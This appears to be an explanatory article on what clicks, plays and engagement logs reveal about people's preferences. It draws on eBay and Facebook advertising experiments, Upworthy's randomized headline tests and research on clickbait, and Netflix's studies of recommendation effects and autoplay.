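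Accidental taps cause a different problem, because they can make good and bad ads look alike. Suppose 0.6% of people deliberately tap one ad and 0.3% deliberately tap another, but another 0.6% tap each ad by mistake while trying to hit a small "close" button. The CTRs are then 1.2% and 0.9%, so an ad that attracts twice as many people appears only a third better. Automated clicks can have the same effect. On the Sowiport library site, crawlers made randomly chosen articles look about as popular as relevant ones. Checking what happened after the click helps with both problems, since people who tap by mistake usually leave at once and crawlers don't buy anything. But it can't identify regular eBay customers who click an ad and then buy something they would have bought anyway.

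### Checking logs against experiments at Facebook

An advertiser that can't switch its ads off might try to estimate their effect by comparing people who saw an ad with similar people who didn't. Facebook can check how well this works because it runs experiments that withhold an ad from a random control group. Gordon and Zettelmeyer (2016) compared the two methods using 15 such experiments. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, extended the comparison to 663 experiments run between November 2019 and March 2020, with a median of about 7.3 million users each.

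The researchers used the control groups to measure each campaign's lift, the percentage by which it raised an outcome such as purchases. They then tried to estimate the same lift from logs without the control groups, using more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, including Facebook's predictions of how the user would respond. One method, matching, compared people with a similar predicted chance of seeing the ad. The other, double machine learning, predicted who would see the ad and who would buy, then tested whether the errors in the two predictions were related.

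| Outcome | Median lift in experiments | Double machine learning | Matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For final steps, the better method's median estimate was nearly five times the experimental one, and the other method's was nearly 13 times. These logs concern people who saw ads rather than people who clicked them, but the problem is much the same as eBay's. Facebook chooses whom to show an ad partly by predicting who will respond, so those who see it were already more likely to buy. Few advertisers have better data, but Gordon and colleagues still blame the data more than the methods, because Facebook doesn't keep everything that influenced each decision to show an ad.

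### Different audiences for two versions of an ad

Advertisers often want to know which of two ads is better, rather than whether either one works. To find out, they can run an A/B test, which assigns users at random to version A or B. On platforms such as Facebook, this assignment decides only which version a user is eligible to see. The platform's algorithm then picks the users who actually see it, and may pick different kinds of people for each version. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain how this "divergent delivery" can make the worse ad perform better in the test.

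In an invented example, an advertiser tests an ad about words against an ad about numbers on an audience of Poets and Quants. The scores measure how strongly each group responds.

| Ad | Response among Poets | Response among Quants | Quants among those shown the ad | Average response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words | 12 | 31 | 42% | 20 |
| Numbers | 8 | 29 | 74% | 24 |

The Words ad does better in both groups, but it averages 0.58 × 12 + 0.42 × 31, or about 20, overall, while the Numbers ad averages 0.26 × 8 + 0.74 × 29, or about 24. The Numbers ad has the higher average because the algorithm showed it mostly to Quants, who respond more to either ad. If both audiences had been 57% Quants, the Words ad would have averaged about 23 and the Numbers ad about 20. The advertiser can't make this correction because the platform doesn't report who is a Poet and who is a Quant.

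Braun and Schwartz encountered divergent delivery in 2018, when they tested job ads for the City of Detroit on Facebook and Instagram. All the ads targeted users aged 18 to 40 within 20 miles of City Hall. Women made up 52.2% of those who saw ads for a domestic violence officer, 49.7% for a data analyst and 47.4% for a patrol officer. These gaps are small, but gender is one of the few characteristics Facebook reports to advertisers, and the audiences may have differed more in ways it doesn't report.

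Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, had access to much more of that information. Four of the five researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, one of them part-time. They examined 181,890 A/B tests from spring 2025 and compared the two audiences in each test on 86 characteristics, including 72 numbers that Meta uses to summarize each user when choosing ads. In 22% of the comparisons, the audiences' averages differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. In 3,204 experiments with a control group that saw no ad, only 0.16% of the comparisons exceeded that threshold.

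Burtch and colleagues say that divergent delivery is intentional and useful to advertisers. A company that will run its campaign through the same algorithm wants to know which version will perform better with the audience the algorithm finds. That is reasonable for choosing an ad, but a researcher asking which message people prefer needs similar people to see both. Burtch and colleagues argue that careful settings can achieve this. They found no sign of imbalance in tests where both versions had identical objectives, targeting, budgets, bidding and placement. But advertisers rarely match all these settings. Only three of the 181,890 tests qualified, and a search over two years found another 17.

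### When clicks are useful

Clicks have a large practical advantage over purchases because there are far more of them. Suppose two ads have CTRs of 1% and 1.2%. A test with about 43,000 impressions of each would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 2% of clicks lead to a purchase, detecting the same relative difference in purchases would take about 2.2 million impressions of each. A small advertiser may never get that many, and even a large one would have to wait.

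The shortcut works only if clicks on the two ads are about equally likely to lead to purchases. If 2% of the first ad's clicks lead to purchases but only 1% of the second's do, the first ad sells more despite its lower CTR. *How Search Engine Advertising Affects Sales over Time* (2020) found that, for a large American online retailer, the share of clicks that led to a purchase mattered much more for sales than the CTR did. That study was observational, so it has some of the same weaknesses as eBay's early estimates. The shortcut also requires similar people to see both ads.

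Clicks are a better guide to an ad's effect when few of the people who click would have bought without it. This is more likely for an unknown company or for ads aimed at new customers. The Facebook comparisons offer some support for this. Estimates from logs were closer to the experimental results for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had probably already dealt with the advertiser.

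Predicting purchases is easier than finding out whether an ad caused them, because the cause doesn't matter for prediction. If a regular eBay customer clicks an ad for a used guitar, she is probably more likely to buy one than someone who ignores the ad. Her click is therefore useful for recommending what to show her next, even if eBay wasted its money on the ad.

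## Upworthy: the same article under different headlines

eBay's experiments changed whether people saw an ad at all. Upworthy, an American website that repackaged online material for sharing on social media, changed only how it presented an article. Its editors wrote several headlines for each article, and the site showed them to different visitors at random. If one headline got more clicks than another, the article can't be the reason, because both headlines led to the same one.

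*The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) contains the results of every such test from 24 January 2013 to 30 April 2015. The 32,487 tests produced about 538 million impressions and 8.2 million clicks, a click-through rate of 1.52%.

### How the tests worked

Each test compared several "packages", which consisted of a headline, an image and sometimes a short excerpt. When a visitor loaded a page, Upworthy's software showed one package at random, often in a sidebar. The site ran only one test at a time. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) reports that every package in a test appeared in the same position, so the position effect can't explain the differences either.

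For each package, the archive lists the headline, a code for the image, and the numbers of impressions and clicks. It has no data on individual readers, how long anyone read, or whether they liked the article. The images themselves are missing, but the codes show which packages shared one. Researchers need to limit headline comparisons to packages with the same image, because otherwise the picture could explain a difference in clicks.

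The site counted an impression each time it sent a package to a browser. Some packages were at the bottom of the page, where not every visitor saw them, so the recorded CTRs are lower than the click rates among visitors who did see them. This applies equally to every headline in a test, so it doesn't affect which one wins.

Comparing different articles is much less reliable. Upworthy's staff told Matias and colleagues that when an article about a celebrity spread widely, the celebrity's fans could temporarily make up most of the people in a test. An article tested on another day would have had a different audience.

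### A fault in the random assignment

In 2023, researchers noticed that some tests had suspiciously unequal numbers of impressions. The likely cause was a cache, which stores copies of pages to handle heavy traffic. Upworthy's software was still choosing packages at random, but the cache seems to have saved a page with one package and shown it to everyone for a while, then done the same with another. If one package ran in the morning and another in the evening, a difference in clicks could come from the readers rather than the headlines.

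Matias, Munger and colleagues (*Author Correction*, 2024) estimate that the fault may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive, all run between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014. They advise anyone studying cause and effect to exclude that period. Matias (2024) reports that seven research teams repeated their published analyses without those tests, and none of their findings changed materially. Newer work, such as *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), excludes the affected tests from the start.

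### Two tests from the archive

*LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reproduces the results of two tests. In one, the first headline offered a cartoon to anyone who knew someone "Afraid Of Gay People". The second began "Hey Dude" and told readers that having an older brother made them more likely to be gay. The cartoon headline got 120 clicks from 4,155 impressions, or 28.9 per thousand. The brother headline got 41 from 4,080, or 10.0 per thousand. The impressions are nearly equal, so there's no sign of the cache fault.

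The difference is 18.8 clicks per thousand impressions. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance if Upworthy repeated the test, is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

where p is each headline's CTR and n its impressions. This comes to 0.0030, or 3.0 clicks per thousand. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, or from about 13 to 25 extra clicks per thousand. The cartoon headline clearly won.

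The other test, of an article about fracking in New York, was less decisive.

| What the headline was about | Impressions | Clicks | Clicks per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A last chance to protect New York's water supply | 2,675 | 15 | 5.6 |
| How "YOU" can help keep fracking out of New York in less than five minutes | 2,639 | 19 | 7.2 |
| Why Yoko Ono is all that protects New York from disastrous fracking | 2,734 | 34 | 12.4 |

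The Yoko Ono headline beat the water supply headline by 6.8 clicks per thousand, with an interval from 1.8 to 11.9. It beat the "YOU" headline by 5.2, with an interval from almost exactly zero to 10.5. The data don't show which of the other two headlines did better.

These intervals are also somewhat too narrow. Upworthy's editors watched the results come in and stopped a test when they were satisfied, so they sometimes stopped while a headline's click rate was high by chance. Combining thousands of tests gives a better idea of which kinds of wording attract clicks.

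### Negative and positive words

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, did this for emotional words. They first developed their hypotheses and methods on a small part of the archive. A journal reviewed the plan and accepted it in principle before they got access to the main sample of 22,743 tests, which prevented them from trying many analyses on it and reporting the most striking one. After they removed tests with only one headline, they had 12,448 tests containing 53,699 headlines.

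Robertson and colleagues used a dictionary to measure the share of positive and negative words in each headline. They then estimated how those shares related to clicks within each test, adjusting for the headline's length and complexity. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

Those percentages are relative to an average CTR of 1.39%, or 13.9 clicks per thousand impressions. One negative word therefore adds about 0.3 clicks per thousand, and one positive word removes about 0.14. A typical package in the archive had around 3,100 impressions, so adding a negative word would have brought it roughly one more click. The cartoon headline's lead over the brother headline was about 60 times as large.

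The effect of negative words is small but probably not due to chance. The results were similar with two other dictionaries and when tests with different images were left out, and nearly identical when the faulty period was excluded. But Upworthy randomized whole headlines rather than individual words, so editors who used a negative word may also have changed the rest of the headline, for instance by making it more specific. The adjustments may not account for that.

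The dictionary also ignores context. It counted "Kind" as positive in a headline that called a question "Kind of Important", and the second most common word it counted as positive was "pretty", which often means "fairly". Only some of the results for specific emotions fit the idea that bad news sells. Sad words raised clicks and joyful words lowered them, as Robertson and colleagues predicted, but fearful words lowered clicks and angry words had no clear effect. The researchers don't claim that readers enjoyed the negative headlines or felt worse for reading them.

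The winning headline is much easier to predict from its full text than the effect of any single word would suggest. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, trained a language model on the archive's tests from before October 2014, excluding the faulty period. They then gave it 2,892 pairs of headlines from later tests, choosing pairs with clearly different CTRs, and it picked the winner 86.5% of the time. Before training, when asked which headline it would click, the model was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. The trained model picked the best of all the headlines in a test, usually about four, 46% of the time.

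The model had access only to the headlines, which were enough to predict these clicks. It therefore learned how wording affects clicks on a given article, not which articles people find worth reading.

Those patterns held from one part of the archive to the next, but they may not last indefinitely. Robertson and colleagues found that later headlines got fewer clicks, and suggest that Upworthy's style worked best while it was new. Changes in the audience or the site's layout could also have contributed. Readers in 2013 may have preferred a certain kind of headline partly because it was unfamiliar. *TEA-Time* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) uses the archive to study the general problem that an experiment measures an effect only at the time it was run.

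### What readers say they want

Upworthy's best-known headlines made people curious by leaving something out, a style often called the "curiosity gap" or, pejoratively, clickbait. In August 2014, Facebook announced that it would show fewer such posts. *News Feed FYI* (El-Arini and Tang, 2014) explains that clickbait got many clicks, which led Facebook's software to show it to more people and place it higher in their feeds. But when Facebook surveyed users, they preferred headlines that helped them decide before clicking whether to read the full article 80% of the time.

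El-Arini and Tang don't give the number of people surveyed or the exact question, and respondents may have wanted to sound sensible. The survey also didn't track what they clicked. Still, the two findings are compatible, because someone can dislike vague headlines in general and still click one, since that is the only way to find out what it means.

Facebook then looked for signs of satisfaction after the click. If people came straight back to Facebook, or if many clicked a link but few liked it or commented on it, the company inferred that the article had disappointed them. Both signs are indirect. For example, a reader who wanted one fact and found it in the first line would also come straight back, but satisfied.

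Two years after the change, Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016) reported in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* that publishers were still using clickbait and users were still asking for clear headlines. Facebook therefore classified tens of thousands of headlines by whether they withheld information needed to understand the article or exaggerated its contents. It used the classified headlines to build a system that recognizes typical clickbait phrases, much like a spam filter.

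What people say about headlines sometimes matches what they click. *Readers perceive question-based headlines more negatively, study shows* describes an experiment in which 2,057 American adults reacted more negatively to headlines phrased as questions and expected to engage less with the stories. Jung and An find that question headlines also got fewer clicks on Upworthy. In one of their test pairs, a headline about Batman's post-traumatic stress that ended "What gives?" had a click-through rate of 0.27%, while a headline for the same article without a question had 1.20%.

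Clickbait may also do less damage than its reputation suggests. Munger, Luca and colleagues (2020), in *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust, and Learning*, found that reading clickbait headlines didn't affect political polarization, trust in the media or how much people remembered. But these findings don't show whether readers were glad they clicked, since a reader can waste time on an article without losing trust in the media.

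### Curiosity as a preference

A click on a vague headline may still express a preference, because people enjoy satisfying their curiosity. According to psychology's information-gap theory, curiosity comes from noticing that you lack some piece of information. It's strongest when the gap is moderate, because you may not care about a subject you know almost nothing about, and you have little left to find out once you know nearly everything.

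Aubin Le Quéré and Matias tested a version of this idea on 8,977 groups of headlines, each with the same article and image. They scored how concrete each headline was by averaging its words' ratings on a five-point scale, where "tomato" scores 5 and "idea" 1.62. More concrete headlines got more clicks in groups where every headline was very vague, but fewer in groups where the headlines were all concrete. At the vague extreme, their model predicts 9.1 clicks per thousand for a more concrete headline and 8.6 for a vaguer one. At the concrete extreme, it predicts 10.6 for the more concrete headline and 11.7 for the vaguer one.

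Vaguer headlines had an advantage in about half of the groups, and more concrete ones in only 9%. Upworthy's readers may have been unusually fond of vague headlines, and concreteness only roughly measures how much a headline leaves out. But the results fit the theory that people click most when they know only part of what they'll find.

*Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* tested this more directly. Participants answered questions about each chapter of an article, then chose whether to read it. Before choosing, some saw how much they had got wrong. Among people who had answered a third of the questions correctly, those who saw their results were more likely to read the chapter than those who didn't. Drawing attention to a gap in people's knowledge made them want to fill it, even though the chapter was the same.

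The objection is therefore right that the click reflects a real desire, but the reader wants the missing information, and the article is just where she can get it. One of Facebook's examples of clickbait was "You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet…". A reader who clicks this wants a name. If the headline had included it, she might not have clicked, and she would have been no worse off. Her click is poor evidence that she wants to read 600 words about the ceremony, or more stories like it.

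In the cartoon test, Upworthy divided visitors at random, so the two groups should have been about equally interested in the article itself. Yet one group clicked nearly three times as often as the other, because the headlines led them to expect different things. Clicks therefore don't measure how much people wanted the article.

A headline can also attract more clicks by being informative. An accurate headline helps people find articles they would enjoy, and their clicks are reasonably good evidence of interest in the subject. Misleading headlines are at the other extreme. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?* distinguishes deceptive clickbait, which disappoints readers because the story doesn't match the headline, from clickbait that arouses curiosity honestly. The CTR doesn't show whether a headline attracted clicks by informing readers,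 deceiving them or honestly arousing their curiosity.

Asking people afterwards whether they were glad they clicked would help. Suppose 60% of the 120 people who clicked the cartoon headline were glad, compared with 90% of the 41 who clicked the other one. Then the cartoon headline would have had 72 satisfied readers and 48 disappointed ones, compared with 37 and 4 for the other. Which headline was better for readers would depend on how bad a wasted click is for them compared with missing an article they would have liked.

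## Netflix: separating taste from recommendation

Upworthy showed the same article under different headlines. Netflix can't run such a simple test, because its software picks from thousands of films and shows to fill each person's screen with the ones it predicts she will play. If she starts a Danish crime series from the top of her homepage, she may have wanted one, or she may have taken whatever was at the top. It's usually hard to tell which from the log, because Netflix recommends such series mainly to people who like them. Prices don't help either, since subscribers pay a flat fee to watch anything.

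Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, built a model to separate people's tastes from the effect of recommendations. It relies entirely on what people play, which Netflix once treated as less important than ratings.

### From star ratings to plays

When Netflix mailed DVDs, it asked customers to rate films from one to five stars. These ratings were its main evidence that anyone had watched a disc, according to *The Netflix Recommender System* by Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), who both worked at the company. In 2006, Netflix offered $1 million to the first team that could predict customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own recommendation system.

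Streaming gave Netflix a record of what each person played, when, on which device, and which recommendations they passed over. Ratings also became less important to viewers. In ETCentric's *Netflix Viewing Activity Is Largely Recommendation Driven*, Netflix's Xavier Amatriain explains that people can stop a streamed program they don't like, while a DVD takes more of a commitment.

Ratings didn't fully predict what people would play. KDnuggets' *Netflix Recommendations* (2012) reproduces part of a post in which Netflix warns that ranking titles by predicted rating can leave out ones a person wants to watch but wouldn't rate highly. Someone might give a documentary about a famine five stars and a baking contest three, but watch the baking contest most evenings. Their viewing may be a better guide than their ratings to what they want after work, though the ratings may better reflect which program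 they admire.

In 2017, Netflix replaced star ratings with a thumbs up or down. It also began showing a "% Match" score beside each title. According to Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, this score comes solely from algorithms that analyze the person's viewing habits and behavior. Netflix still lists ratings among the signals it uses.

Netflix tests changes to its recommendations by randomly assigning members to different versions, usually for two to six months, and comparing how much they watch and how many cancel. The results can contradict what people say. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that customers ask for as much choice as possible, but that a few compelling options work better. Netflix also tested two lists of titles similar to *House of Cards*. People often judge the list with the original version of the show to be better, but the other list did better in the test. Netflix considers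 a version better if it keeps more people watching and subscribing, which isn't necessarily what people mean by better.

### The homepage and its artwork

The Netflix homepage has one large title at the top, called the billboard, and rows of smaller ones with names like "Top Picks for You". In 2015, a typical page had about 40 rows of up to 75 titles each. But Netflix's consumer research suggested that a typical member lost interest after 60 to 90 seconds, having looked at 10 to 20 titles, perhaps three of them in detail. The US catalog had about 7,000 titles in October 2025, so someone who looks at 20 has considered less than 0.3% of it.

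Netflix chooses the rows for each profile and varies them because people's moods change and several members of a household often share a profile. A log full of cartoons and horror films may therefore come from a parent and a child rather than one person with unusual tastes.

Netflix also varies the picture for each title by viewer. In an example from Prototypr's *Artwork Personalization at Netflix*, a fan of Uma Thurman might see her on the artwork for *Pulp Fiction*, while a fan of John Travolta might see him. Dezeen's *Netflix targets different film artworks to suit users’ viewing habits* describes an algorithm that responds to the genres and actors a person watches most. To learn which pictures work, Netflix can show some at random. Slides from a Netflix talk at QCon (2018), a software conference, illustrate a simple version in which the system shows a random image a small share of the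 time and otherwise shows the image it predicts will work best.

Upworthy assigned its headlines at random, but Netflix mostly chooses artwork to suit each viewer. If Thurman's fans play *Pulp Fiction* more often, the log alone doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the film and how much from her face in the artwork.

Past plays also affect what Netflix shows next. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe a feedback loop in which Netflix recommends high-engagement titles to many people, which produces more engagement. Most of Netflix's statistical models didn't account for this loop in 2015.

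### Intrinsic taste plus a bonus

Zielnicki and colleagues used the viewing records of about two million US users over 35 days in February and March 2025. In their model, each user either plays one title on a given day or plays nothing. A play counts only if it lasts at least a set number of minutes. If someone watched several titles in a day, the researchers picked one at random. They included titles people found by searching as well as those on the homepage.

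For each user, title and day, the model adds up

utility = intrinsic utility + recommendation bonus + random variation.

A title's intrinsic utility is its value to a user apart from any effect of recommending it. To calculate it, the model describes each title with a list of numbers, which it learns from viewing patterns instead of from genres or casts. It builds a matching list for the user from what she has watched, and updates that list as she watches more. The model then multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds the results. If her list is (2, −1) and a title's list is (−2, 2), its intrinsic utility to her is 2 × (−2) + (−1) × 2 = −6. Low values like this are normal, because watching nothing has a utility of 0 and most people don't watch any particular title on a given day.

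The learned numbers make sense as descriptions of titles. In the model, *Love Is Blind* is most similar to its British version and to *Married at First Sight*, and very different from the action film *Faster*.

The recommendation bonus is how much a title's utility rises when the title appears on the homepage. A title has separate bonuses for the billboard, for the first five places in the first five rows, and for the first ten places in the first ten rows. Zielnicki and colleagues treat the bonus as covering two effects, which they don't estimate separately. A recommendation can make someone aware of a title, and it can suggest that the title will suit her.

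The logit formula then turns utilities into probabilities. Suppose a user could play title A, title B or nothing, and Netflix recommends only A.

| Title | Intrinsic utility | Bonus if recommended | Chance of a play when Netflix recommends only A | Chance of a play when it recommends neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −6 | 1.1 | 0.74% | 0.25% |
| B | −5.5 | Not recommended | 0.40% | 0.41% |

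With the bonus, A's utility is −4.9, which is 0.6 higher than B's, so she is about 1.8 times (e^0.6) as likely to play A as B. But if Netflix recommended neither, she would be about 1.6 times as likely to play B as A, because she prefers B apart from the recommendation. Ranking A and B by how often she plays them would therefore put her preferences in the wrong order.

### Estimating the bonus

If Netflix always recommends A and never B, the log can't show whether people watch A more because they prefer it or because it's recommended. Search results in a fixed order pose the same problem. To distinguish the two explanations, A has to be missing from some pages where it would normally appear, or B has to appear on some where it normally wouldn't.

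Netflix deliberately creates some of this variation by adding randomness to its recommendations to learn what people will play. Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026) reports that the company routinely runs subtle experiments on the homepage. Zielnicki and colleagues compare users with similar viewing histories and assume that the differences in what Netflix recommended to them are as good as random. If two people have watched much the same things, but only one has a new baking show on her homepage, the difference in their chances of playing it estimates the bonus.

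This assumption could fail because the model represents a user by her viewing history, while Netflix also records things like the device and the time of day. If Netflix recommends short comedies late at night, when people would be more likely to play them anyway, the estimated bonus could include the effect of the hour. Zielnicki and colleagues checked this by re-estimating the bonuses with data from an experiment that changed recommendations at random, and got similar results.

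The researchers used the same experiment to test the whole model. For five weeks, Netflix changed the recommendations for eight groups of about a million users each. Each group saw more of one kind of title, such as films or unscripted shows, in place of other titles chosen at random. The researchers then measured what users did instead of playing the titles that lost space. If those titles lost 1,000 plays and one series with more space gained 200, the diversion ratio to that series is 20%. If users watched nothing in place of 300 of the lost plays, the diversion ratio to watching nothing is 30%.

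Zielnicki and colleagues fitted the model to a control group whose recommendations hadn't changed, then used it to predict the diversion ratios in the other groups. The predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured ratios and accounted for about 73% of their variation (R²). The test was demanding because the model had to predict the effects of changes that weren't in the data used to fit it. It was also imperfect because the researchers couldn't query Netflix's recommender directly and had to use a second model to guess which titles it would have put in the vacant places.

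### Simulating worse recommendations

The researchers then used the model to simulate what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender with a simpler one. They measured engagement as the chance that a user plays anything on a given day. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of every title's squared share of viewing, which rises when a few titles account for more of the total.

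| Recommendations | Change in engagement | Change in concentration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Titles chosen at random | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Older type of personalized system | −4% | +37.5% |

The older system uses matrix factorization, which predicts tastes by giving each user and title a list of numbers. Netflix relied on this approach about ten years earlier, and the winners of its $1 million prize had used it too. But Zielnicki and colleagues simulated a basic, untuned version that doesn't represent any particular system Netflix ran. A well-tuned version might have lost less than 4%.

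On the other hand, the bonus was estimated while people were getting fairly good recommendations. If Netflix started recommending titles at random, people would presumably learn to ignore them, so engagement could fall by more than 16%. Zielnicki and colleagues therefore think their estimates are probably lower bounds. All three simulations also change recommendations much more than the experiment that tested the model, which changed them about as much as Netflix's routine tests do.

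Even so, 16% is small compared with the best-known figure about Netflix's recommendations. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt reported that the system influenced the choice of about 80% of the hours people streamed. Like eBay's attributed sales, that figure includes viewing that would have happened anyway. The 16% is an estimate of what Netflix would lose with a much worse recommender. The two figures use different measures and come from different years, and even a random page recommends something. But they are consistent, because many people open Netflix intending to watch something and will search for a title, continue a series or pick from a poor selection.

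This also means total engagement is an imprecise measure of whether people get what they want. If a user settles for one title because the one she would prefer isn't on her homepage, engagement doesn't fall.

### Selection, exposure and targeting

Recommending a title to an average user about triples her chance of watching it, according to the model. Her chance is still very small, so this doesn't mean that people watch whatever Netflix recommends. In practice, Netflix recommends titles to users it expects to be interested, rather than to average users.

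Zielnicki and colleagues therefore compare two probabilities: the chance that a person watches a title when Netflix has picked her to see it, and the chance that an average user watches the same title without a recommendation. They divide the difference into three parts. An invented example shows the calculation in plays per 1,000 users.

| Users | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
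| --- | --- | --- |
| Average users | 1 | 3 |
| Users Netflix picks | 10 | 30 |

The gap is 30 − 1 = 29 plays. Selection accounts for nine of them, because the users Netflix picked would have played the title ten times anyway, compared with once for average users. Exposure accounts for two, the number of plays a recommendation adds among average users. Targeting accounts for the other 18, because the recommendation adds 20 plays among the users Netflix picked, 18 more than among average users.

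In the Netflix data, selection accounts for 51.3% of the gap, targeting for 41.9% and exposure for 6.8%. These averages give more weight to titles that Netflix recommends more often.

Under Netflix's actual system, more than half of the gap would remain if Netflix stopped recommending the title to the people it had picked. When the researchers simulate random recommendations, which aren't matched to anyone's tastes, exposure accounts for most of the gap. The log therefore contains a lot of information about what different people like, beyond what Netflix chose to show them.

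Taste explains only part of the other 93.2%, which also includes the gain from targeting. That gain requires both a suitable person and a recommendation. Without the recommendation, the targeting gain and the exposure effect would both disappear, and together they make up 48.7% of the gap. A title's play count therefore still depends heavily on whether Netflix recommends it.

The targeting share also depends on the form of the model. In the model, a title's bonus is the same for every user, so people respond differently only because their tastes and options differ. In the example, the recommendation triples plays in both groups, which adds more plays in the group that started with ten than in the group that started with one. If people with a strong interest in a title tend to find it without help, a single bonus could overstate the recommendation's effect on them.

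Selection is also an imperfect measure of taste, because the model infers intrinsic utility from past viewing, which Netflix's earlier recommendations helped to shape. Suppose Netflix recommends true crime to someone for a year and she watches a lot of it. The model will give true crime a high intrinsic utility for her, whether she always liked it, came to like it, or mostly watched what Netflix showed her. Advertising and conversations with friends can also affect this estimate.

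Targeting helps moderately popular titles most. Hits appeal to so many people that choosing the right audience matters less, and very obscure titles may be too niche for Netflix to find their audience. For titles in between, low play counts may result from poor targeting as much as from a lack of appeal.

### An experiment with better recommendations

Those shares come from a model, but Netflix has also directly measured the effect of improving its recommender. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start. The other got every improvement Netflix introduced during the period, such as new ways to weight plays, viewing time and thumbs ratings when training the system.

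The improvements led people to play something on 0.21% more days, watch for 0.37% more hours, and try 1.2% more titles. These effects are small, but they come from only two months of changes to a system Netflix had been refining for two decades.

The experiment gives some evidence about whether people liked what they watched. People watched 1.3% more titles for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter, on the first day, and they gave 0.57% more thumbs up. But the proportion of titles that people watched for that long fell slightly, as did the proportion that got a thumbs up. The proportions watched for at least 15 or 45 minutes didn't measurably change.

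The new recommendations could explain both the increase and the decrease if they mainly led people to try more titles. Someone who used to start 20 titles and stay with 14 might now start 22 and stay with 15. She has found more that she likes, but the share she stays with has fallen from 70% to 68%. Consistent with this explanation, Aridor and colleagues found that titles people play later in a sequence tend to suit them less well. After allowing for the extra plays, they couldn't tell whether people's other choices had become better or worse matches.

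Whether the extra viewing was good for people depends partly on what it replaced. An additional film might replace an hour of channel-hopping or an hour of sleep, and the data don't show which.

### Engagement and welfare

Zielnicki and colleagues say that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare, but they decline to make precise claims about how much people benefit from recommendations. The bonus in their model shows that a recommendation changes what people choose, but not why. Suppose a recommendation adds 1.1 to the utility of a film for two people. One had never heard of the film and is delighted to discover it. The other had a better film in mind but plays this one because it's on the screen and typing with a remote is tedious. The first person benefits from the recommendation and the second may not, but both have the same bonus in the model.

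Netflix was also closely involved in this research. Five of the modeling study's six authors were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth, Guy Aridor, was a paid contractor who no longer has a stake. Everyone who wrote the paper on the experiment with improved recommendations worked at Netflix during the project. Only people with access to Netflix's systems could have run these experiments, and the researchers report results unfavorable to the company, such as the slight fall in the share of titles that got a thumbs up. But a finding that the recommender mostly works by matching people with things they like is commercially convenient for Netflix, and independent researchers would need the company's data to check it.

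### Turning off autoplay

Researchers outside Netflix can still study features that users control, such as autoplay, which starts the next episode after five seconds unless the viewer stops it. Netflix turns autoplay on by default. People can turn it off only in a web browser, but most participants in the study below usually watched on a television.

Schaffner and colleagues (2024), in *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*, recruited 76 moderate to heavy Netflix users in the United States. They randomly assigned 38 to turn autoplay off and 38 to leave it on for 10 to 17 days. A browser extension checked the setting. Afterwards, participants requested their viewing records from Netflix and gave them to the researchers, who compared the study period with the previous six months.

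People who turned autoplay off watched 21 fewer minutes a day relative to the control group, a large difference given that they had previously averaged about 50 minutes. Viewing rose in both groups during the study, perhaps because taking part made people think about Netflix, but it rose less in the group without autoplay. That group's viewing sessions also became 17.6 minutes shorter relative to the control group's, and the average pause between programs within a session grew by about 24 seconds.

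The pause gave some people a chance to stop. One participant said that having to press a button made her more aware of how many episodes she was watching, and that she often wouldn't start the next one if she was cleaning. In UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay*, Brennan Schaffner argues that five seconds is hardly enough time for viewers to reconsider what they came to do. The experiment didn't include longer countdowns, so it doesn't show how much time would be enough.

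The size of the effect is uncertain. The study was small and short, and it excluded anyone who had previously turned autoplay off. To judge whether the changes were unusual, the researchers compared them with 164 earlier 11-day periods, but those periods overlapped heavily. Six months contains only about 16 separate 11-day periods, so the comparison provided less evidence about normal variation than 164 separate periods would have.

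Netflix also can't tell from its records whether someone is watching or has just left the television on. Several participants said they used Netflix as background noise or to fall asleep. With autoplay on, Netflix keeps playing and logging episodes after a viewer falls asleep. Some of the missing 21 minutes may therefore be episodes that nobody was watching. Removing those minutes would make the log more accurate without changing how much people watched.

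All participants had autoplay on before the study, but 62% disagreed that they liked programs to play automatically. Still, 95% felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix. Afterwards, about half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, often because it was convenient, and about a third planned to leave it off. They made these plans without knowing the study's results. Someone who learned that autoplay added 20 minutes to her evening might change her mind, or she might still prefer the convenience.

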